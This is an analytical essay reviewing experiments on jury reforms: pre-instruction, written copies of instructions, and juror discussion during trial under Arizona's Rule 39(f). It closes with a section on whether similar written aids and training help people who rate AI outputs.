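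All of these reforms simplify the judge's instructions on the law, but the hardest material in a technical case usually comes from the experts. A question trail for one of the Roundup cases might ask whether the plaintiff had used the weed killer, whether it can cause his type of cancer, and whether it was more likely than not a cause of his illness. These questions would stop jurors from building their story around the wrong issue. But to answer the second question, they would still have to weigh rodent experiments against epidemiological studies, and clearer instructions would not make either easier to follow.

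None of these experiments simplified an expert's own testimony, so they can't show whether doing so would help. The closest is an experiment on directions about memory, a subject on which psychologists sometimes testify. In *Evaluating witness testimony* (2021), the judge's direction had to warn jurors that memory is unreliable, give them enough information to judge the point for themselves, explain in which kinds of case the problem arises, and come before the evidence (the next section covers timing). In a mock jury study with 411 participants, this direction improved jurors' knowledge more than a basic one did and also helped them apply that knowledge to the facts. The gain seems to have come from the fuller explanation rather than from fewer or simpler words.

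A judge can explain the science to jurors in plain words when it is reasonably settled. When the two sides' experts disagree, the judge can't do this without appearing to choose between them, so the experts have to simplify the science themselves. Each expert then decides what to leave out, and some omissions would help the side that called them. The lawyers and a higher court can check a rewritten instruction against the law, but jurors have to rely on cross-examination and their own questions to find out whether an expert's simplified account is fair.

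## Does it help to instruct jurors before they hear the evidence?

Judges can also explain the law before the evidence, so that jurors know what they have to decide while the witnesses are testifying. Most judges already give some instructions at the start of a trial. The psychologist Reid Hastie, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Five Methods of Instructing the Jury*, cites a survey of Oregon trial judges, published in 1981, in which almost all of them did so. They usually explained the jurors' duties and the presumption of innocence, but much more rarely the elements of the crime or claim. Pre-instruction adds those elements. The judge still gives full instructions at the end, and Susman and Jolly know of no court that has skipped them because it gave early ones.

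Susman and Jolly counted seven states in 2017 whose rules required judges to explain the substantive law before the evidence, and two, Nevada and Texas, that prohibited it. The number requiring it is probably a little higher than seven, because their list omits Arizona, whose Supreme Court began to require early instructions in 1995, according to Greene and Bornstein's *Precious Little Guidance* (2000). In most of the country, the judge decides whether to give early instructions.

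### What early instructions might do to a listener

Hastie quotes a trial judge who compared a juror to an assistant going to a hardware store for a tool. The assistant will do better if he knows which tool he needs before he goes in than if he finds out after he has left. A juror in a Roundup trial who knows from the start what the plaintiff has to prove can connect each study to that question as an epidemiologist describes it. A juror who learns this three weeks later has to recall testimony that may not have seemed important at the time.

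Supporters of early instructions also argue, in Greene and Bornstein's summary, that jurors judge evidence as it arrives, whatever the judge tells them to do, so they may as well judge it by the right standard. Some claim that most jurors make up their minds after the first few witnesses, but Hastie rejects this account of how jurors decide. The case for early instructions doesn't depend on that claim, because undecided jurors also have to choose what to pay attention to.

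One argument against early instruction is that people who have settled on a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Jurors who hear the definition of robbery and then the prosecution's witnesses may start to fit the testimony to the definition before the defence has called anyone. Hastie also suggests that jurors who concentrate on the legal questions may miss subtleties in the evidence, and that a jury whose members all listen for the same things will have fewer different memories to share when it deliberates. Having fewer memories to share is a drawback only if what jurors would otherwise have noticed matters to the verdict.

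Some of this bias arises without any early instruction. According to Newswise, Carlson and Russo found that jurors interpret new evidence in favour of the side they already prefer. The researchers suggest telling jurors before the trial not to lean even slightly towards either side until they have heard everything, and cite unpublished evidence that people who know about the bias can largely avoid it. It is doubtful that a judge's warning would achieve this in court, because a warning about other jurors' false claims had no effect in the experiment described in the previous section.

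### Four plaintiffs with different injuries

Lawsuits with several plaintiffs are a good test of pre-instruction because researchers can see whether jurors distinguish between the claims. A jury that awards four plaintiffs the same sum may get the total right but give too much to the least injured and too little to the most injured.

ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1993), in *Juror Competence in Civil Trials*, used this measure with 48 adults eligible for jury service. Each heard one of four versions of a lawsuit over toxic injuries. The experts' evidence was either highly or moderately technical, and the judge explained the law either before or after the evidence. In the early versions, the judge explained the law on liability (whether the defendant was legally responsible) before the evidence on liability, and the law on compensation before the evidence on compensation.

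Jurors who heard the law before the evidence gave the most severely injured plaintiff the highest award and the least severely injured plaintiff the lowest. Jurors who heard it afterwards did not distinguish between the four plaintiffs. According to Greene and Bornstein, they gave slightly more to the least injured plaintiff than to the most injured, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

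The participants' accounts of the case suggest why. Jurors who had heard the law first included more probative evidence (evidence that bears on a point in dispute) and fewer irrelevant details and personal evaluations. On a recognition test, they were also better at identifying statements from the trial and rejecting statements that had not been part of it. Notes did not help jurors reject such statements in the murder trial experiments, so early instructions may help memory in a way that notes do not.

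The recognition result has a possible flaw that Hastie had pointed out in an earlier experiment by Kassin and Wrightsman. Jurors instructed last hear the instructions between the evidence and the memory test, which may make them forget some of the evidence. This delay is less likely to explain the awards, since a juror could forget many details and still remember who was most seriously ill. A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared instructions before the evidence with instructions after it, whereas real courts choose between instructing jurors only at the end and instructing them both before and after the evidence.

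In the first study in *Nominal and interactive groups* (Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues, 1995), jurors heard the law before the evidence, after it, at both points or not at all. Some deliberated and others decided alone. Among those who decided alone, jurors instructed before the evidence again distinguished between the plaintiffs, while those instructed after it did not. Deliberation did not help jurors instructed after the evidence to make the distinction.

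Deliberation also improved recall of the evidence only among jurors who had heard the law early. This counts against the worry that early instructions make jurors all remember the same few facts, leaving them nothing to teach one another. It seems more likely that these jurors shared an idea of what mattered and could use it to prompt each other's memories.

### A simple robbery and the older experiments

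Early instructions made much less difference in a simple criminal case. In 1979, Hastie showed a 90-minute film of an armed robbery trial to people serving in a Massachusetts jury pool and formed 53 six-person juries. Every jury heard the judge's instructions at the end. One group also heard about fifteen minutes of instructions before the evidence, covering the elements of the crime, the standard of proof and how to judge witnesses' credibility. Another group received a written copy of the final instructions to use while deliberating. The table compares these two groups with juries that had only the spoken instructions at the end. The first two rows are average scores on short memory tests, and the last two are the average number of remarks per deliberation.

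| Measure | Spoken, at the end only | Spoken, before and after | Spoken at the end, plus written copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of the evidence | 9.7 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Recall of the judge's instructions | 6.1 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Remarks about reasonable doubt | 12.0 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| Remarks about the presumption of innocence | 3.5 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Jurors who heard the law twice remembered no more of it, or of the evidence, than jurors who heard it once. They talked about reasonable doubt and the presumption of innocence nearly twice as much, but this isn't clearly an improvement, since a jury that returns to reasonable doubt 22 times may be taking it seriously or may be confused about it. Hastie watched recordings of the deliberations and thought that the juries with written copies of the law said little about procedure because they could settle a point quickly by looking it up.

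Hastie concluded that the early instructions had little effect on how jurors behaved or reasoned, though he acknowledged that his measures might have missed subtle effects. Early instructions could also add little in the robbery trial, because the jury only had to decide whether there had been a robbery, whether the robber was armed and whether the defendant was the robber. Most people would listen for those facts without a judge's help. By contrast, jurors who have to divide compensation among four people with different illnesses need to know what the law compensates.

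Other early experiments also found that the timing of instructions affected jurors' understanding of the law more than their memory of the trial. According to *Law Reform by Courts, Legislatures, and Commissions Following Empirical Research*, people in studies published between 1973 and 1982 often understood the law better if they heard instructions both before and after the evidence. But Hastie reports that when Elwork, Sales and Alfini varied the timing in one of their 1977 experiments, they found no reliable effect on memory for trial information.

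Kassin and Wrightsman's 1979 experiment is the most useful of the older ones on whether early instructions bias jurors. College students watched a one-hour video of a criminal trial and heard the judge's instructions before it, after it or not at all. Those who heard them first were much less likely to convict than the others. If early instructions made jurors look for confirmation of the first case they heard, which was the prosecution's, convictions should have gone up. Hastie reports that the students instructed first were less confident that the defendant had done what the prosecution claimed, but did not demand stronger proof than the others.

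One explanation is that the effect depends on what the judge tells jurors to look for. Criminal instructions stress that the defendant is presumed innocent and that the prosecution must prove every element, so a juror who hears them first may listen for gaps in the prosecution's case. Hastie found no reliable difference in verdicts, but only 10 juries were instructed early and 11 at the usual time, so the margin of error on a difference in acquittal rates would be over 40 percentage points.

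### The Wisconsin trials

Heuer and Penrod tested preliminary and written instructions in the Wisconsin courts, where they had also tested notes and questions. *Instructing Jurors* (Heuer and Penrod, 1989) reports on 67 trials, randomly assigned to use each procedure or not, with questionnaires from 550 jurors. Their 1988 article on notes and questions has the same numbers of civil and criminal trials, so the two articles almost certainly describe the same trials. An earlier account of a Wisconsin project covers the same four procedures in 62 trials held between January 1984 and April 1985, half civil and half criminal, with 511 jurors. It is probably an early report on the same project. The three publications should therefore count as one experiment, and agreement between them is not replication.

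The jurors who received early instructions did not recall the evidence or the judge's instructions any better and were no less confused about the trial, but they were more satisfied with it. The early instructions also helped them follow legal guidelines in reaching their decision, and judges did not find the procedure impractical or too demanding. Greene and Bornstein describe the benefits as small. They point out that the list of common instructions Heuer and Penrod gave judges did not include the law on damages, so it is unclear whether any Wisconsin jury received early instructions of the kind that had mattered in the toxic injury experiments.

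The finding on legal guidelines is the most important of these and also the least certain. It comes from questionnaires rather than a test. The account of the 62 trials mentions the gain in satisfaction but no evidence that any of the four procedures made jurors' decisions better informed. If the trials are the same, the two accounts must differ because of the few cases added later or how the researchers analysed the answers, and either would make the finding on legal guidelines look fragile. The finding that recall did not improve is also weak because, as with notes, one questionnaire had to cover every trial.

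In Wisconsin, jurors who had written copies of the final instructions seemed to have fewer disputes about what the instructions were. The copies did not help them recall what the judge had said, make them more satisfied or shorten the trials. Written copies did not improve recall in Hastie's mock juries either. Jurors who had them scored lowest when they had to recall the instructions from memory, probably because they had relied on the copy instead of memorizing it, but they rated it as more useful than jurors rated their own notes. Courts should not expect jurors with written copies to know the instructions by heart, because they don't need to.

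### When the experts are hard to follow

The mock jury evidence is less encouraging for the most technical trials. In a second study, Bourgeois and colleagues varied how difficult the evidence was. Hearing the law early led jurors to examine the evidence more systematically when the testimony used less complex language, but biased them towards the plaintiffs when the testimony was technically difficult.

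Their first study had already raised this possibility, because early instructions and deliberation together led to larger awards. Greene and Bornstein suggest that the early instructions may have told jurors what kind of evidence would justify compensation, so that they looked for it and found it. Alternatively, the instructions may have led to larger awards by helping jurors understand the evidence, which favoured the plaintiffs in that trial. The first study can't separate these explanations. The second supports a bias, at least for difficult testimony, because jurors leaned towards the plaintiffs under the conditions in which they were least likely to have understood the evidence. According to Greene and Bornstein, a 1990 American Bar Association study of complex cases reported a similar result.

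For example, suppose the judge in a Roundup trial tells jurors at the start that the plaintiff must prove that the weed killer can cause lymphoma and that it caused his. The plaintiff's expert then spends a morning on a meta-analysis that most of them can't follow, and concludes that the weed killer does cause lymphoma. Jurors who can't assess the analysis can still recognize that it concerns a point on the judge's list, and may treat that point as proved. The defence's expert may have a good reply, but it will be just as technical, and jurors will have no obvious way to connect it to the judge's list.

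The experts' language can also affect verdicts by itself. Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) played 120 mock jurors different versions of a civil trial in *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clearly on their side and the experts described it in technical language. This suggests that difficult language can make a strong case look stronger, and early instructions may add to that advantage.

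The 1993 experiment also included a highly technical version of the trial, but if the four versions had equal numbers of jurors, only 12 people heard the law early in that version. If awards typically varied by $100,000 from juror to juror, the margin of error for comparing two groups of 12 would be about $80,000, so the experiment could have detected only a very large bias. The 1995 study is therefore the main evidence that the benefit disappears when testimony is very hard, and it needs repeating with a trial in which the evidence favours the defendant. In that trial, early instruction would lower awards if it improved understanding, but raise them if it biased jurors toward the plaintiff.

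The best-supported benefit of pre-instruction is that it helps jurors tell strong claims from weak ones, though the evidence comes from one group of researchers and from mock trials that jurors could follow. Pre-instructed jurors also had better recall in those trials, which were complex civil cases, but not in the robbery film or in the Wisconsin courts. The only gain that showed up clearly in real trials was that jurors felt more comfortable.

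A judge could reduce the risk of bias by telling jurors at the start what would establish a claim and what would defeat it, such as evidence that the illness had another cause. The Seventh Circuit judges already included the defences in their early instructions. But jurors who know which question an expert is answering still need to understand the answer, and explaining the science may help them do that more than explaining the law.

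## Does it help to let jurors discuss the evidence during the trial?

Jurors who can't follow an expert might get help from one another, but in most American courts they can't discuss the evidence until deliberation. By then the expert may have left the stand weeks earlier and can no longer answer questions. Arizona's Rule 39(f) lets civil jurors discuss the evidence during recesses if they are in the jury room, every juror is present, and they "reserve judgment about the outcome of the case until deliberations commence." Judges usually explain that jurors may discuss the witnesses, testimony and exhibits, but not who should win.

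### Hopes and fears

The committee that proposed the rule gave four reasons for it:

- Jurors would understand the evidence better if they could talk it over.
- They could raise questions and share impressions promptly, instead of saving them for deliberation or forgetting them.
- A juror's tentative judgments might come into the open, where the other jurors could test them.
- Jurors would have less reason to hold forbidden conversations or form cliques. In one earlier trial, jurors who shared a car to court had formed opinions without the rest.

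Supporters expected discussion to help most in long trials, where a small early mistake can affect how a juror understands much of the evidence. For example, a juror who mishears when an injury began may judge every later witness by the wrong date. By the time the jury deliberates, the other jurors may have forgotten the detail that would correct the mistake.

The main objection is that early discussion hardens the opinions jurors form when they have heard only the plaintiff's witnesses, who testify first. A juror who says on the second day that the defendant is to blame may find it awkward to back down, and psychologists have found that people who commit themselves in public sometimes resist changing their minds. If other jurors come to agree, the defence has to persuade a jury that has already half decided. Critics also worried that a forceful juror would dominate, and that alternates (spare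 jurors who hear the trial but normally leave before deliberation) would influence a verdict that the law leaves to the other jurors.

This objection assumes that jurors will find the plaintiff's case convincing until they hear the defence's. But the defence makes an opening statement and cross-examines the plaintiff's witnesses, so jurors may spend a recess discussing weaknesses in the plaintiff's story. Going first isn't always an advantage either. Diamond and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people a summary of a civil trial. The side that went first had the advantage when people decided after a short delay, but the second side had it when a long gap separated the two sides and people decided straight after the second. Jurors form opinions even when they don't discuss the evidence, so the question is whether allowing discussion makes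 early opinions more common or harder to change.

### Questionnaires from 161 trials

The first team to test the rule randomly assigned civil trials in four Arizona counties between June 1997 and January 1998. *Speaking rights* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, 2002) reports on 161 trials, about 80% of the civil jury trials held in that period. In 85 of them the judge told jurors they could discuss the evidence under the rule's conditions, and in 76 the judge gave the traditional order not to. Afterwards the judge, jurors, lawyers and litigants filled in questionnaires.

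The groups differed slightly by chance. The trials without discussion were a little more complex, and in one county the judges more often thought the evidence favoured the plaintiff in the trials with discussion. The researchers allowed for both differences in their analysis.

In 31% of the trials that allowed discussion, jurors reported that they had not discussed the evidence before deliberation. Some of these trials were short and had few recesses, and in others a juror was often missing. Some jurors did not believe that the judge had allowed discussion. One recalled wondering whether she had heard the judge correctly, and she still wasn't sure when the jury reached its room.

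Most jurors who discussed the evidence during the trial liked doing so. Of the 471 who did, 79% said the discussions had helped them understand the evidence, and 85% said the jury had remembered it accurately. But Diamond and colleagues note that jurors in the two groups gave similar answers when asked how well they had understood the evidence and the law. As in the Seventh Circuit project, jurors said a feature they liked had helped them, but the comparison between groups did not show that benefit.

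Judges, too, mostly favoured the rule (73%), but only about half of the lawyers and litigants did. Lawyers who had tried more than 100 jury cases liked it least, with roughly two-thirds opposed. Hans, Hannaford and Munsterman (1999) report in *The Arizona Jury Reform Permitting Civil Jury Trial Discussions* that people with experience of the reform were more likely to support it.

To test the main objection, the researchers asked jurors when they had started leaning to one side, when they had changed direction, and when they had made up their minds. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. About a tenth of each began leaning during the opening statements, and just under a quarter during the plaintiff's evidence. Jurors allowed to talk also reported changing their minds as often as the others. However, *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 2000) found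 that permission to talk did affect how sure jurors said they were of their preference when deliberation began.

The answers about timing are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The questionnaire listed "discussions with jurors during trial" as one stage at which jurors might have changed their minds. Of the jurors whose judges had forbidden such discussions, 21.9% chose it, compared with 21.4% of those who were allowed to talk. Only 14% of the jurors under the ban admitted to discussing the case with other jurors, so many of them must have misread the question or confused these discussions with deliberation. If jurors could not reliably say whether they had changed their minds before or during deliberation, their answers are a poor test of whether early discussion hardens opinions.

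Among jurors allowed to discuss the evidence, 31% admitted to informal talk with other jurors that broke their instructions, for example when somebody was absent, compared with 14% of jurors under the ban. They were less likely to have discussed the case with family or friends, as the committee had hoped, but the difference is tiny (11% against 14%).

### Cameras in the jury room

In the second experiment, Diamond and colleagues recorded what jurors said. A 1998 order from the Arizona Supreme Court let them film civil juries in Tucson and temporarily suspended Rule 39(f) for a comparison group. Two small cameras near the ceiling covered the jury room, and a technician recorded whenever at least two jurors were there. Another camera in the courtroom pointed at the witness box, so the researchers could check jurors' recollections against the testimony. Jurors, lawyers and litigants all had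 to consent. Over 95% of jurors agreed, but lawyers and litigants were much more reluctant, and only 22% of eligible trials took part.

The researchers planned to randomly assign 60% of the trials to allow discussion and 40% to forbid it. In the end, 37 trials allowed it and 13 forbade it, partly because the researchers departed from the plan. Lawyers in medical malpractice cases rarely agreed to take part, so the researchers put all four such trials in the discussion group to learn as much as possible from them. In at least one other complex case, the judge was unwilling to forbid discussion, and the researchers agreed to allow it to keep the trial in the study.

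Eight of the 50 trials were unusually long or complex, and seven of those allowed discussion. The eight averaged 52 hours, three times as long as the rest. Comparing all 37 trials that allowed discussion with all 13 that did not would have mixed the effect of discussion with the effect of harder cases. Diamond and colleagues therefore set the eight aside and compared the other 42, of which 30 allowed discussion and 12 did not. Two of the 30 had no usable recess, which left 28 for most comparisons. Nobody has a randomized comparison for the complex trials, where supporters expected discussion to help most.

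The cameras may have affected behaviour, but probably not much once jurors began discussing the case. Most juries mentioned the cameras a few times, often as a joke, and nine never did. Jurors still made cruel remarks about litigants' weight, complained about the lawyers, and suspected one judge of balancing his chequebook. Diamond and colleagues think the cameras may have had more effect on whether jurors obeyed the rules. At least one jury that carefully waited for every member to be present seemed aware of being filmed, and some juries barred from discussing the evidence may have kept quiet for the same reason. If so, jurors in ordinary trials break the rules more often than the recordings suggest.

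### How much jurors talked, and who was missing

Diamond and colleagues divided the time in the jury room into ten-minute periods and noted whether anyone mentioned the substance of the case. In the 28 trials where jurors were allowed to discuss the evidence, someone did so in half of the periods. In the seven complex trials among them, someone did so in 57%. In the 12 trials where discussion was not allowed, someone still mentioned the case in 14% of the periods, mostly with brief remarks that the others ignored or cut off.

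Jurors often ignored the condition that everyone had to be present for discussions. Across the 35 juries with permission and at least one recess, jurors talked about the case in 28% of the periods in which somebody was missing, compared with 54% of those in which everybody was there for at least part of the time. In one long trial, jurors discussed the case in 34 periods, and in 26 of them the whole jury was never together during the discussion. Many of the breaches were short exchanges among early arrivals, but in a car accident case, eight jurors worked through the physics of a collision, including whether a driver would move forward or backward first, while a ninth was out of the room. This was the kind of conversation the rule was supposed to encourage among the whole jury.

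Jurors knew the rule at least most of the time. In 28 of the 35 juries, somebody mentioned the conditions for discussion, often to stop a conversation. Two juries even stopped talking when a member went to the toilet next door. Others followed the rule at first but lost patience with the smokers, who left at every break.

The rule did not seem to reduce talk with outsiders. On the questionnaires from the filmed trials, 15% of jurors who were allowed to discuss the evidence said they had talked about the case with family or friends, compared with 10% of those who were not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the 161 trials was in the opposite direction.

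### Did jurors correct one another?

The recordings are good evidence that jurors checked facts with each other. On average they asked one another for information or clarification nearly twice in every 10 minutes available for discussion, and disagreed about a piece of evidence about once every 20 minutes. They also tended to talk about witnesses while the testimony was fresh, mentioning a witness in 54% of the recesses straight after the testimony but in only 43% of other recesses.

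To find out whether these conversations ended with the right answer, Diamond and colleagues chose five of the longer and more difficult trials. They picked out every exchange about what a witness or document had actually said, and compared the outcome with the trial record. Added together, their counts for the five trials come to 244 exchanges:

| Outcome of the exchange | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 216 |
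| Essentially correct | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |
| No answer from the other jurors | 5 |
| Unclear, or impossible to check | 20 |

Nearly every answer that the researchers could check was right, even though the testimony had confused at least one juror. Some of these jurors had notes and notebooks, which probably helped, because eight jurors with notes on different parts of the testimony are more likely than one to have the right fact.

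One exchange shows how discussion during the trial can help jurors, and how easily it could have misled them. The jurors were trying to establish what was wrong with an injured man before his accident. One juror said that he already had back and knee problems, but a second objected that the knee problem had not begun by then. When someone mentioned 1995, the first juror agreed that the problem that year had been the man's back, and the second added that the knee trouble dated from 1997. Both were now mistaken, and the first had apparently given up a correct memory. Another juror then correctly pointed out that the 1995 record also mentioned a knee problem. Without that juror, the discussion would have spread the error, which can matter a great deal in an injury case because a defendant does not usually have to pay for a problem that the plaintiff already had.

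The accuracy figures are limited evidence of comprehension. They cover only points that a juror raised, so a misunderstanding shared by the whole jury would not appear. Jurors might also have corrected the same errors in deliberation, without discussing the evidence during the trial. And the figures cover only what the witnesses said, which a juror can get right without understanding what it proves. More than half of the exchanges in the five trials were about what to infer from the evidence (53% by the counts for each trial, although the article's summary gives 64%), and the researchers couldn't mark those right or wrong.

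Jurors couldn't correct one another when none of them knew the answer. In two car accident trials, the jurors concluded during their discussions that the plaintiff could win only if the defendant was entirely to blame. A typical comment was "Well, they're both responsible, so why don't we just send them home?" Arizona law allows a jury to divide the blame and reduce the award to match, but these jurors didn't learn this until the closing arguments and the judge's final instructions. Both juries found for the defendant, though the judge in each case would have divided the fault.

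It is impossible to know whether those juries would have decided differently if they had not discussed the case during the trial. But in two similar cases, the lawyers explained divided fault in their opening statements, and the jurors' discussions showed that they understood it. Both juries divided the blame. Four trials are too few to prove much, but they suggest that jurors who discuss the evidence during the trial need pre-instruction, because without it they may spend days agreeing on the answer to the wrong legal question.

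### Early verdict preferences

Diamond and colleagues also counted every explicit statement jurors made during a recess about an issue the jury would have to decide. A remark that the defendant seemed to be driving fast did not count unless the juror added that he was therefore at fault. Of the 35 juries that had permission and an opportunity to talk, 22 (63%) made at least one such statement. There were 201 in all, 35 of them from one jury. The juries under the ban made none, except for one whose bailiff had mistakenly told them to start deliberating.

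Allowing discussion therefore does lead jurors to voice early preferences, but not in the direction critics feared. On who was responsible, 89 statements favoured the defence and 34 the plaintiff, and most remarks about money also favoured the defence. Nearly four-fifths of the statements came after at least one defence witness had testified. On average, two or three jurors per jury made such statements. They occurred in 11% of the available periods, although the share was over 40% in some short car accident trials. Other jurors objected only occasionally. In 12 of the 22 juries, someone reminded the others to wait for the rest of the evidence, and in some cases the others carried on anyway.

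Critics worry mainly that jurors will feel bound by what they say during the trial. The researchers compared what jurors said during the trial about who was responsible with how they voted later. In 8 of 19 juries, at least one juror who had voiced a preference took a different position when deliberation began, and in 11 of 20 juries at least one had changed by the final vote. Early statements were clearly not binding, but these are counts of juries rather than jurors. A jury in which six people voiced a preference and only one later changed sides is included in the count, so the figures could be just as high if most jurors had stuck to what they first said.

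Jurors who stay with their first opinion may have been right from the start. In one trial, five jurors made 12 remarks in favour of the defence and none for the plaintiff, and the judge also thought the evidence strongly favoured the defence. The researchers therefore checked whether juries that made many early statements reached verdicts the judge disagreed with.

| Early verdict statements | Trials | Judge and jury agreed | Judge and jury disagreed |
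| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| One to six | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine or more | 10 | 6 | 4 |

This is the most worrying result in either experiment. If the five disagreements had fallen at random among the 32 trials, four or more would have landed in the bottom row only about one time in forty. Two of the four were the trials with the misunderstanding about divided fault, and the judges rated the other two as evenly balanced. Close cases produce disagreement anyway and may provoke more argument during recesses, so the talk may not have caused the disagreement. Diamond and colleagues see little evidence that early statements systematically distorted verdicts. That is a fair reading of such small numbers, but early statements may still have distorted some verdicts.

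### Did discussion change verdicts or understanding?

The two experiments share several outcome measures, and on three of them the group with the higher figure in one experiment had the lower figure in the other. The 32% in the table is calculated from separate figures for juries that used their permission to discuss the evidence and juries that did not.

| Measure | 161 trials, with permission | 161 trials, without | Filmed trials, with permission | Filmed trials, without |
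| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and jury agreed | 82% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Jury was unanimous | 32% | 49% | 79% | 58% |
| Jurors who talked with family or friends | 11% | 14% | 15% | 10% |

The margin of error on the difference in judge–jury agreement is about 11 percentage points in the larger experiment and about 30 in the filmed trials, so neither comparison shows an effect. The larger experiment did find a statistically significant drop in unanimity (Arizona accepts a civil verdict if three-quarters of the jurors agree). Jurors in the trials with discussion also reported slightly more conflict, at 2.1 against 1.9 on a seven-point scale. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that complex cases, close evidence and domineering jurors explained the conflict, and that discussion made no separate contribution. The filmed juries were, if anything, more unanimous when they could talk,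 so there is no consistent sign that discussion unites or divides a jury.

The filmed trials showed little other effect of discussion on how juries worked. Deliberations averaged 91 minutes with discussion and 117 without, but they ranged from ten minutes to seven hours, so the difference could be due to chance. In both groups, the average jury held its first vote after about 20 minutes. Plaintiffs won 64% of the trials with discussion and 67% of those without. Juries submitted about 14 questions to witnesses with discussion and 15 without. Jurors helped one another plan questions, and sometimes warned that a witness had already left, but this didn't change the total.

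Jurors who could discuss the evidence found the expert testimony easier, rating it 5.35 out of 7, compared with 4.65 among those who could not. This was the only statistically significant gain, but it is the result that matters most for complex evidence, and supporters had predicted it. The judges thought the experts in the discussion trials were, if anything, slightly harder to follow, so the gain probably wasn't due to easier testimony. Diamond and colleagues also accounted for similarities among jurors on the same jury.

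Even so, this result is not strong evidence. Judges rated expert testimony in only nine of the trials without discussion, so a few unusually obscure experts could account for much of the gap. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures. If there were twenty, chance alone would produce at least one gap this unlikely nearly one time in five. Finally, jurors' ratings of ease measure how well they felt they had followed the experts. A juror who hears a confident explanation during a recess may find the testimony easy even if the explanation was wrong.

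The questionnaires covered enough trials to reveal a fairly large shift in agreement or unanimity, but they relied on jurors' memories of when they formed an opinion. The recordings captured jurors stating verdicts early, breaking the conditions for discussion and correcting mistakes, but covered so few trials that a difference of 30 percentage points in plaintiffs' success rate could have gone undetected. Neither method could show what silent jurors were thinking, and neither team tested jurors' understanding. The evidence that discussion during the trial improves comprehension therefore consists of jurors' self-reports, including one favourable comparison, and the recorded corrections.

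### A mock jury experiment

Diamond and colleagues wrote that the only scientific way to learn the effects of early verdict statements would be to give the same case to many juries, letting only some discuss the evidence during the trial, and that this was practical only as a simulation. Fifteen years later, Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung published a mock jury experiment on such discussions. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, their main finding was that discussion before deliberation can systematically bias verdicts.

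The bias favoured evidence that jurors heard late, not the side that spoke first. Juries that had already discussed the earlier evidence seem to have treated it as covered, so the newer evidence had more influence when they deliberated. In an ordinary civil trial this would help the defence. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, recommends that lawyers save some surprises for later in the trial. If lawyers did this, jurors would have less time to discuss important evidence.

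This is some reason to doubt the reassuring field results, since the field experiments were too small to detect a moderate bias in verdicts. Most of the early verdict statements in the filmed trials favoured the defence, which is consistent with such a bias, but jurors may just have found the plaintiffs' claims weak. Even in the filmed trials without discussion, the jury favoured the defence more than the judge did whenever the two clearly disagreed. A mock trial also presents the evidence over a short period, so jurors gain little from discussing it while it is fresh. The experiment is better evidence that discussion can bias a verdict than of how often it does so in court.

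### Improving the rule

Diamond and colleagues thought small changes could prevent many of the problems they had recorded. Judges explained the conditions for discussion once, at the start, and afterwards usually just told jurors to "remember the admonition". The researchers suggest that judges repeat the instruction and post a written copy in the jury room. This would take almost no effort, and the Seventh Circuit trials suggest that reminders work, since jurors there asked questions only if the judge repeated the offer. Reminders might work less well for discussion, because most of the filmed juries already knew the rule and broke it when it was inconvenient.

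Another proposal is to have jurors choose a temporary leader for the discussions, who would check that everybody was present and prevent side conversations. The jury would choose its foreperson separately when deliberation began, but jurors might keep the temporary leader out of habit, even though they picked that person before they knew one another. The researchers also recommend telling jurors early which verdicts will be open to them, which could have prevented the misunderstanding about divided fault. Jurors should also be told that a question for a witness has to reach the judge before the witness leaves.

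None of this would necessarily stop jurors from treating the early evidence as settled. A judge could ask the jury to review the first witnesses' testimony when it deliberates, but no one seems to have tested that.

It is also unclear whether the rule would be safe in criminal trials. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out that criminal verdicts usually must be unanimous, that prosecutors have a heavier burden of proof, and that jurors may identify more readily with a victim than with a defendant. Early discussion might strengthen a bias that such jurors already share. *Let's Give Them Something to Talk About*, a law review note, recommends that more courts allow discussion, but the field experiments it could draw on involved only civil cases.

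Diamond and colleagues also suggest not introducing discussion in short trials, because jurors remember the evidence in them well enough. They would allow it either at the judge's discretion in long and complex cases or automatically in trials expected to last more than a week. The benefits are most plausible in these trials, but the evidence is also most limited there, because the filmed trials included seven complex cases with discussion and only one without.

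## Could written aids help people who rate AI outputs?

The written aids that courts have tried all have rough counterparts in rating work. Early instructions and plain-language instructions are like the guidelines and training that raters receive before they start. A juror notebook is like the source documents and glossaries that a rater can consult, and a checklist is like a rubric. Jurors' notes are like the reasons a rater writes down for a score, or the passages a rater marks as having led to it.

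Raters are easier to test than jurors because a researcher can plant an error in an AI's answer and count how many raters find it, whereas most trials have no known correct verdict. But few experiments have given a written aid to only some raters and scored everyone against known answers. Most experiments with a similar design tested students or a few annotators (people who label or score data for researchers and developers).

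### Guidelines and training

Raters normally read the guidelines before they see any outputs, so they already have the equivalent of pre-instruction. The open question is how much training to add. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw two texts at a time and picked the one they thought an AI had written. Those who received feedback on their answers were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not and 50% for guessing.

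Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they mistook a feature of human writing for a sign of AI writing. A rater like that does more damage than one who guesses, because collecting more of their ratings only repeats the mistake. Nobody in the feedback group was consistently wrong, presumably because people dropped bad rules once they saw them fail.

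Training without much feedback seems to do less. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), an older experiment, tested three short kinds of training, and none significantly improved people's ability to recognize machine-written text across subjects. People who had studied examples paid more attention to what the text said, but their scores hardly changed. Both experiments tested whether people could tell who had written a text, not whether they could tell if it was true.

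Some research teams train annotators for much longer. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), annotators received nine pages of instructions and five difficult practice cases for each of three tasks. The researchers checked their answers, gave detailed feedback, and set five more cases for anyone who made major mistakes. The training took about two weeks, but the team had no untrained group for comparison, so the project can't show that it made annotators more accurate.

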